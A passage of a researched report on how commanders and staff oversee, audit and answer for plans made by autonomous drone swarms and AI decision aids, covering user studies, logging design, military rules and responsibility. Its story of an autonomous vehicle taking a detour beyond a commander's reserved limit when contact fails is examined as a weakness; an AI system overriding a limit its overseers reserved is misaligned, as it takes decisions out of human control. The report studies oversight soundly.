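Signal temporal logic extends the kind of logic in Chen and colleagues' system with time limits, such as a deadline for a rescue. Its building blocks are measured quantities compared with a threshold, such as a robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, as *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains. A designer can then require each condition to hold throughout a period or at some moment within it. An order for a search drone might be

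$$\Box_{[0,60]}(\text{height} \geq 30) \;\wedge\; \Diamond_{[0,45]}(\text{area searched})$$

The drone must stay at least 30 metres up for the first 60 minutes and finish searching its area within the first 45.

Such formulas are short and exact, and their designers often describe them as easy to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made such claims, but none had tested them on anyone except its own authors.

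Siu and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory therefore tested 62 adults, some of them members of the public and some researchers who work with formal logic. The cases came from a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the opposing robots never moved. Each participant saw 30 of 60 cases, each with a starting position and a specification, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer yes, no because some of the plans would lose, or no because no plan could meet the specification.

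On average, participants got 45% right. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%, but answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually judged specifications that allowed a loss to be valid, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For example, an officer might approve the formula for the search order above after picturing a drone that searches its area and flies home. But the formula doesn't require the drone to come back, so a drone that searched its area and then flew out to sea until its battery died could also satisfy it.

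Expertise helped only a little. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 who knew them best were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Writing the formula in English or drawing it as a decision tree did not significantly change accuracy, although people preferred the English version. A plain-language summary of a swarm's rules may therefore make military staff feel better informed without helping them find the faults.

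The participants were new to the task, and trained staff might do much better. But the specifications had at most 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues say that all but the simplest mobile robots would need longer ones. A swarm's rules would also have to cover how the drones interact.

Siu and colleagues propose showing people example plans alongside the formula, or asking them which of several specifications is valid. A model checker could supply the examples by searching for a flight that satisfies the formula but loses the drone. An officer would find it much easier to reject such a flight than to imagine one. But the checker can find that flight only if someone has already specified that losing the drone is a failure.

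### Assistants that answer questions

An officer can ask a language model about a plan instead of working through diagrams or formulas. CAE, which makes simulators, tested such an assistant in its own simulation, GESI, with help from Dstl. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which the participants were ten CAE employees with no military experience.

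Each participant protected a site with a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. They had to send units to investigate and then deal with threats, some of which were harmless, such as a lost civilian. Everyone played four rounds, two with five threats that came one at a time and two with 14 that could overlap. In one round of each kind, the assistant was available to suggest the next step and answer typed questions.

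The assistant didn't improve performance, and it seems to have worsened it in the busy rounds. With 14 threats, participants investigated 84% of them without the assistant and 67% with it, a difference of about two threats. They dealt with about 42% either way. The assistant made no significant difference in the quiet rounds.

Eye-tracking suggests this is because participants spent about 20% of their time looking at the assistant's text instead of the simulation. Yet they hardly used the assistant to examine the plan, asking it roughly one real question per round.

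Most of its advice seemed credible to the researchers, but it made some errors that a person could have caught by glancing at the map or the list of units. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. When a participant asked whether more armed units were available, its answer was yes, although there was only one.

The study was small, and the task was so simple that people may not have needed advice. The assistant had no access to the units' positions, and it ran on OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, and a better design could show its advice on the map. But any reading will still leave a swarm commander less time to watch the swarm. Price and colleagues didn't plant errors in the advice, so their results cover performance and attention, not how many errors people catch.

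### When software replaced the staff

Between 2004 and 2006, DARPA tested RAID, a system that estimated where a hidden opponent was and what it would do next. The experiments used real officers and removed the people who would normally question the software. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes how the tests worked.

An officer commanded simulated infantry in a city, in missions that included rescuing a downed aircrew. The organisers randomly assigned the officer a staff of four in half of the wargames and only RAID in the other half. Five or six military experts, typically retired officers, played the opponent without knowing which kind of support the officer had. The organisers ran a new experiment of 20 to 30 games about every six months.

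Kott and Milks compared how accurately the staff and the RAID software located the opponent's forces. They imagined a circle around each estimated position and enlarged the circles until they contained half of the real positions, so a smaller radius meant a better estimate. The radius was 76 metres or less for 60% of RAID's estimates and 115 metres or less for 60% of the staff's. It was 50 metres or less for 34% of RAID's estimates and 10% of the staff's.

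The software was clearly better on this measure, but some of its lead may have come from more recent data. RAID's log had a position for every minute, while the staff recorded a new estimate about every 15 minutes. The measure also excludes the worst half of each estimate, so software that placed half of the opponent's forces perfectly and could not locate the rest would get an excellent score, even though its commander could still be ambushed.

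The experiments show that software can take over part of a staff's work and that researchers can test this fairly, with random assignment and an opponent who doesn't know which side has the software. They don't show whether commanders made better plans with RAID or noticed when its estimates were wrong. A commander who uses RAID in place of four assistants also loses four people who might object to a bad estimate.

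### Do military people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A person may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a swarm commander might send drones to the wrong valley because the software recommended it, or leave an inlet unsearched because no alert appeared. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

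Two recent experiments seem to complicate many writers' expectation that officers will trust machines too much, especially under pressure. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets a target identification task. The cadets answered, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets were less prone to bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

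Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training in AI and decision-making may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers from a single course, and the public had taken the test earlier, when AI was less familiar. The test was also a 12-minute survey, taken in conditions very different from those of a night in a command post.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a close replica of military targeting software. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the main problem was aversion to the software rather than automation bias, especially when the risk of collateral damage was high. Explanations reduced the aversion.

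Some of that caution may be healthy, since people should be harder to convince when civilians could die. But aversion to automated systems can also get people killed. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

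People also make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues. This is a problem for auditing good software. If 97% of a tool's plans are viable, as with the best tool in DASH 3, an officer may well check 30 plans in a row without finding anything wrong, and might naturally check the next one less carefully.

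### When do explanations help people reject bad advice?

When people are less averse to a machine's advice, they accept more of it. This is an improvement only if they don't also accept more of its mistakes. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and officers accept 60% of each kind. They accept 54 right recommendations and six wrong ones. If explanations raise both rates to 80%, they accept 72 right ones and eight wrong ones. The officers now use the software more, but they're no better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

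A useful explanation would raise the first rate and lower the second. To do that, it probably has to give people something they can check. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence for this from an experiment in which people looked for defects in video games with help from an AI model. When the model misjudged a defect, people who saw its output were right only 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for people working alone. Extra background knowledge raised the figure to 27.4%. But when the model described the game accurately and only its verdict was wrong, the description helped people overrule the verdict.

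Suppose the explanation for a search plan is that the drones will avoid the valley because of strong wind. It would be more useful if it included the wind speed and the time of the measurement, which an officer could compare with the latest forecast. If the explanation is that the route "balances risk and coverage", the officer has nothing to check but might still find the plan more convincing.

Fluent explanations can also be wrong about what the machine did. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which language models explained robots' behaviour from their logs. Users of one system found its explanations clear, but the explanations weren't consistently accurate. In another study, people preferred a language model's explanations to those from a rule-based program. Models have improved a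 great deal since then, but an officer still can't tell from the style of an answer whether it's true.

An explanation of a recommended plan cannot help a commander find a better plan that the system never showed. War on the Rocks distinguishes this problem from ordinary automation bias, in which the commander can see the alternatives but gives them too little weight.

### What must a swarm's log hold?

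Any explanation of what a swarm did depends on the records its drones kept. In the auction described earlier, three drones swapped areas because a headwind had changed one flight time. An auditor would need several kinds of record to reconstruct that decision.

| Record | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| The commander's order, limits and later instructions | Had the commander allowed the drones to swap areas? |
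| The version of the software on each drone | Were all three running the program that the staff had tested? |
| What each drone sensed, with the time | Why did A's flight to area 1 go from four minutes to six? |
| Every message sent and received, with a number | Did C know that area 2 was gone when it bid for area 3? |
| The options each drone considered, including losing bids | Was there a better plan that the auction missed? |
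| Any random numbers the program used | Would the drone do the same again in the same situation? |

The list follows from how swarms make decisions, and nobody seems to have tested how much of it auditors need. It would cover many of the questions experts ask when a swarm goes wrong, such as how many robots agreed and what information they exchanged. For a learned policy, the log should also include the network, because an update during the mission could replace it.

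Numbering the messages matters because the drones' clocks may disagree. If A's clock runs two seconds fast, the log could show C reacting to a bid before A sent it. But if C recorded receiving A's message number 7, A must have sent that message first, regardless of the timestamps.

Engineers can test whether a log is complete by feeding it back into the drone's software. If the software makes the same decisions again, the log holds everything that affected them. If it turns left where the real drone turned right, something is missing from the log. A replay confirms what the drone did with its information, but it can't show what the swarm would have done without the headwind. The staff would need to simulate the whole swarm to find that out, because a different choice by one drone would have changed the messages the others received.

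A basic log needs very little storage. Twenty drones would save 360,000 entries in half an hour, which would take up 36 megabytes at 100 bytes each. Video needs far more, about 1.1 gigabytes per drone over the same time at five megabits a second, but that still fits easily on a small memory card.

The difficulty is getting the records off the drones. The swarm would need 160 kilobits a second to transmit the basic log live and 100 megabits a second to transmit the video. A hundred drones would need five times as much. If an opponent is jamming the channel, even the basic log could crowd out messages the drones need to coordinate. If the drones hold their records until they land, the staff loses the records of every drone that doesn't come back, which are likely to be the ones it most wants to read.

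Designers could compromise by keeping the full log on board and transmitting only a short record of each decision. If each of the twenty drones changed its task once a minute and sent 500 bytes to explain why, the swarm would need only about 1.3 kilobits a second. Other drones could store copies. If each drone has an independent 10% chance of being lost, a record held on three drones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being lost. Drones in the same valley may well be lost together, though, so the copies should go to drones that are far apart.

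Another choice is how much of each received message to log. If every drone hears every other drone, one round of messages produces 380 receipts in a swarm of 20 and 9,900 in a swarm of 100. Each drone could save space by recording only the sender and message number, because the sender's own log has the contents. But if the sender crashes and its log can't be recovered, the contents of its messages are lost too.

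### Can a language model do the debrief?

Nobody will read 360,000 log entries in a debrief, so software will have to choose which ones people see. Gu and colleagues, also at Lincoln Laboratory, built a tool that does this for one person and one AI agent with 15 minutes to build a house together in the video game Minecraft. Afterwards, the person can replay video from both points of view, with the agent's decisions marked, and ask a language model about what happened.

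The language model answers from a written description of the mission and a log of events, not from the video. One type of agent follows a decision tree, and its log includes the exact branch behind each action. If this agent keeps chopping wood when the person already has enough, the person can ask which phase of its program it was in and learn why it carried on. This works well because the agent has readable rules and the log records which one applied. The log for a learned policy may have no such entry.

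The tool saves events rather than regular readings to keep the log easy to analyse. This is sensible for a single agent, but it could hide a fault in a swarm, where robots drifting slowly apart might never count as an event. Gu and colleagues have proposed a test of the tool. Researchers would add errors to the agent's perception, decisions or actions, and see whether people who use the tool are better at finding the cause. They haven't reported any results.

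The US Air Force is trying a descendant of this tool. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has delivered a prototype called ARCADE to the unit that experiments with large uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside human pilots. Pilots can ask ARCADE about an aircraft's mission data much as they would question another pilot in a debrief. The developers say that pilots could find the same answers in the raw data, but that ARCADE would save a lot of time because a debrief may involve dozens of questions. They acknowledge that the language model may invent things, but have not published how often it does so or how often pilots notice.

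The review tool Harper describes for the Mindgame tournament is easier to check than ARCADE, because the players remember what they were thinking and can tell when the language model's account of a decision is wrong. A pilot who asks ARCADE why an uncrewed jet turned back cannot check the answer from memory and would have to ask for the log entry behind it.

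## What do military rules ask of the person who approves a swarm's plan?

None of the main public rules specifies how well a commander must understand a swarm's plan before approving it. The most detailed rules apply only to weapons, so they don't cover a swarm that searches for a missing aircrew or, in most cases, the software that planned the search.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

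The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, an American group that follows weapons policy, notes that neither this version nor the 2012 original clarifies the phrase. The vagueness has some use, because a crew under missile attack has seconds to decide while a staff planning tomorrow's operation has hours. But it leaves commanders without a standard for how much of a swarm's plan they need to understand.

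The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not. Someone who approves the use of a semi-autonomous weapon therefore has to know which targets it will attack, while someone who approves an autonomous one may know only the kind of target, the area and the time.

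Some of the directive's requirements come close to auditing. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Trained operators must be able to see which actions they have to take, which ones the system will take, and what state the system is in. Testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which is relevant to swarms. But these requirements apply to the system and not to each plan it makes. A swarm could meet all of them when it enters service and still produce a plan a year later that its commander can't explain. The directive also doesn't define "relevant personnel", so the person who can explain the swarm may be an engineer far from the command post.

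One requirement applies during a mission. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms requires a new review. This rule would be hard to apply to a swarm like the one described earlier, whose robots receive an improved policy during deployment. The officials can't review every update, so they would probably have to approve the updating method and its limits in advance, much as a commander might approve an auction.

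The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover a search swarm or software that only plans searches. Software that picks targets for an armed swarm would presumably count as part of the weapon, but it's less clear whether a separate tool that drafts options for a staff would. Exercises and experiments don't count as operational use, so an armed swarm can take part in them without the second approval. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

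The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020 and reprinted in the directive, do cover planning software. Under them, personnel remain responsible for the AI they use, and the relevant people must have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it works in operations. A staff officer who approves a plan from such a tool therefore has some duty to understand it, but again nobody has defined how much.

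On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the same memo calls for AI that respects the chain of command. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

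New doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets could affect staff work more directly. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 but didn't publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans initiate them now. The doctrine calls for ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

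The official was describing the present and the doctrine was describing a possible future, so the two don't necessarily conflict. But the change would make an officer's job harder. Officers can now withhold an order if they doubt the plan, but if they were monitoring software, they would have to notice its mistake and stop it in time.

### British policy, NATO policy and legal reviews

British and NATO policies are more general. They cover military AI as a whole, so they apply to planning software and search swarms as well as weapons. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI opposes weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, and NATO's 2021 principles require clear human responsibility for the use of AI. Under both, AI should also be understandable to the people who rely on it, but neither sets a test for whether a staff has understood a particular plan.

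Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews.

The reviewing lawyer has to understand what the swarm can do, but not what a particular commander intends to do with it. A lawyer can't judge whether a swarm will spare civilians if its engineers can't predict how it will behave as a group. It's also debatable whether planning software counts as a means or method of warfare. A program that only draws search routes almost certainly doesn't, but one that recommends targets might.

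In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up some Pentagon reviews. It sets a target of ten days for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, once the reviewers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, won't face extensive review. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, which could make approval the easier choice. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed. The memo covers only counter-drone systems, and ten days would be very short for a swarm because a reviewer would also need evidence about its emergent behaviour.

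### Where the UN talks stand

The UN talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know precisely what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. The law of war already applies to these weapons, so armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Countries disagree about whether to add rules specific to autonomous weapons, and whether those rules should be binding.

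The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, which held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block a new measure.

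The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The experts had already agreed on possible elements of the instrument. For now, the talks place no new duty on a person who approves a swarm's plan, and even a strong treaty would probably leave out search swarms and most planning tools.

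The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. How many swarms the ban would cover depends largely on what "unpredictable" means. If it means that nobody can predict each drone's path, the ban would cover almost every swarm. If it means that nobody can predict what the group will attack, and roughly where and when, a swarm with well-tested limits might be allowed.

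### Should a person approve every action?

Under the strictest view of human control, a person must approve each action before the machine takes it. The main advantage is that the person can use the latest information. A plan that was acceptable at dawn may be unacceptable by noon because a family has moved into the area, and someone who approves each action has a chance to notice.

A large swarm makes too many decisions for a commander to approve each one. If 100 drones each request a change of task once every ten minutes, the commander receives ten requests a minute and has six seconds for each. The drones also need a working radio link to send these requests, so an opponent could paralyse the swarm by jamming the link. It makes more sense to require approval for the few actions that could do serious harm, such as an attack, than for every change of search area.

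Few specialists demand approval of every movement. The usual term is "meaningful human control", and Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four features that its definitions tend to share:

- Operators have the training and information to make sound decisions.
- They can intervene, and have enough time to understand what is happening first.
- The system is reliable and behaves predictably.
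- Someone is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

Hepworth and colleagues still find this too restrictive for war, because it assumes that a person can watch the machine and step in. They note that the UN expert group has switched to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### Is it enough to set the intent and the limits?

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead. They base it on mission command, which NATO and most Western armies profess to use with people. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The commander would do the same with a machine, and could stay in command even when the radio failed. The idea's greatest strength is probably that it fits how armed forces already assign responsibility.

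They illustrate it with an invented story about one ground vehicle, not a swarm. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander tells an autonomous vehicle to take the soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly hidden one, and a slow, steep one that is very well hidden. For each route, it estimates the time, the risk of detection and the chance of a breakdown. The commander chooses the partly hidden route, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey and recommend what to do. The vehicle then repeats back the mission and its main limits.

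On the way, dust reveals the vehicle's position, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3%, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

On a one-hour journey, the limit would have allowed three extra minutes, but the detour would have needed just over four. Few officers would want a wounded soldier to wait by a fallen tree because a detour exceeded the limit by about a minute. Hepworth and colleagues treat the decision as good initiative, the kind a commander would expect from a person.

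But the story also shows a weakness in the proposal. The commander had set a limit at which the vehicle should consult a human, but when the human couldn't answer, the vehicle crossed it and began the detour before approval came. If the detour had led into a minefield, the commander would have had to answer for a decision that they had reserved for themselves but the vehicle had made. An armed swarm that exceeded its limits in the same way during an attack would violate Directive 3000.09, which requires a weapon in that situation to stop or get more input.

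The commander could have avoided the problem by adding one sentence, such as "if you can't reach me, you may add up to 10%". A good set of limits for a swarm includes a rule for lost contact, because jamming is likely to cut contact when the swarm most needs instructions.

A harder problem is whether the machine has understood the commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has formalised or even defined the machine's side. They also expect machines to delegate parts of a mission to other machines. In a swarm, the commander's intent might then pass through several machines before it reaches the drone that acts on it.

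### When is a human in the loop only a formality?

Longo, whose review concerns disaster response more than war, focuses mainly on whether a person's approval is meaningful, rather than when it is given. In Longo's view, people need to be able to understand what the system does, contest it and answer for it. Longo cites research that sets out four conditions for effective oversight: the person must have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions.

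A swarm commander could easily fail the first two. Suppose a screen shows "new search plan, 94% confidence" and a button marked "approve". If the commander can't see which areas the plan leaves out, or if the drones will fly it in ten seconds regardless, pressing the button records the commander's approval but doesn't make the plan any safer. Longo uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure that many others helped to cause, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

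The main objection is that these conditions may be too demanding. Nobody has established how much a person has to understand for oversight to work, and an officer who stops to contest a plan may use up the hour that a missing aircrew needed. Automation bias could also make oversight fail even if the officer has all the information.

Longo would let a swarm search, map and navigate by itself, while people decide on the mission's purpose, its boundaries, the acceptable risk and any exceptional cases. This is close to meaningful human command, and the two approaches are fairly compatible. Setting limits beforehand is the only practical way to control most of a swarm's movements, and Longo's conditions are a good test of whether the commander was in a position to set them. A commander who bans flights over a village should know how reliably the drones will stay out of that airspace in strong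 wind, and should be able to refuse the mission if nobody knows.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is reorganising how it buys, tests and uses autonomous systems. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September 2026. It says the command would build autonomous and robotic capabilities and provide them across the armed forces.

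The command doesn't exist yet. Hegseth's memo sets 1 October 2027 as the target date, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create the command without new legislation but must notify Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need a new law. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

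These plans deal with money, staff and organisation, and it isn't yet clear what they will require a commander to know about a swarm's plan. They could still affect audits through testing. A joint task force for autonomous warfare is to handle operational testing, training and deployment, and a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work closely with users may notice practical faults sooner, but they may also find it harder to fail a system that their own commander wants to use. Directive 3000.09 has a separate official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judge whether major weapons have met the standard, and that independence would be worth keeping.

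### Who is responsible if the plan changes after approval?

Suppose the drones in the earlier auction respond to a stronger wind by swapping areas, as the commander's order allows. One takes a new route over a village, where it crashes and injures someone.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover this case, because the drones are unarmed. Longo recommends matching responsibility to each person's actual ability and authority. Under that principle, who is responsible depends on why the drone was over the village.

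| Why it happened | Who should answer first | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The staff warned that drones might cross the village, and the commander accepted the risk. | Commander | The order and the staff's written advice |
| The staff checked the first routes but not the others that the auction could produce. | Staff | Records of what the staff checked |
| The order banned flights over the village, but a programming error made one drone ignore the ban. | Developer | A replay of the drone's log |
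| The ban failed whenever drones swapped areas, and no test included a swap. | Tester, along with the developer | The test plan and results |
| The commander launched in wind stronger than the tested limit. | Commander | The manual and the weather report |
| An update changed the drones' behaviour after testing. | Whoever released it without new tests | The software version on each drone |

Existing American rules support parts of this division. Directive 3000.09 covers only autonomous weapons. It requires commanders to use them in ways consistent with their design and testing, and requires new tests after a system is changed. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 makes development teams fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI helped to write,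 and requires them to record the models and versions they used. The instruction covers planning tools as well as weapons.

More than one row can apply at once. If a staff ignored a warning about a developer's error, both are responsible, and the developer remains responsible even if the order was careless. An investigation should also ask why people failed. Longo distinguishes between people who were overloaded or lacked the skill, people who knowingly broke a rule, and people who reasonably disagreed about what the rule should be. If a commander missed one of ten requests in a minute, improving the system would probably help more than punishing the commander.

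The hardest case is one in which everyone did their job. The staff checked the likely routes, the code had no obvious error, and the tests were thorough, but an unusual mix of wind, lost messages and swaps sent the drone over the village. Researchers call the result a responsibility gap, because harm has occurred and nobody seems to deserve the blame. Longo describes how each person can then point to someone else. The developer met the requirements, the tester followed the test plan, and the commander relied on both.

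Hepworth and colleagues think the worry about such gaps is overstated, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a machine. They are right that people made the decisions, but that doesn't show how to divide responsibility among them. In this case, it is probably fairest to hold the organisation responsible, since it chose to fly a swarm it couldn't fully predict. It can compensate the injured person, explain publicly what happened and change the tests, even if no officer deserves to lose their job.

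A commander who confirms the swap in flight, as in the story of the wounded soldier, becomes responsible for letting it continue if they had the time and information to stop it. If the radio had failed and the order allowed the drones to swap areas without approval, the commander would have accepted the risk of a swap before launch.
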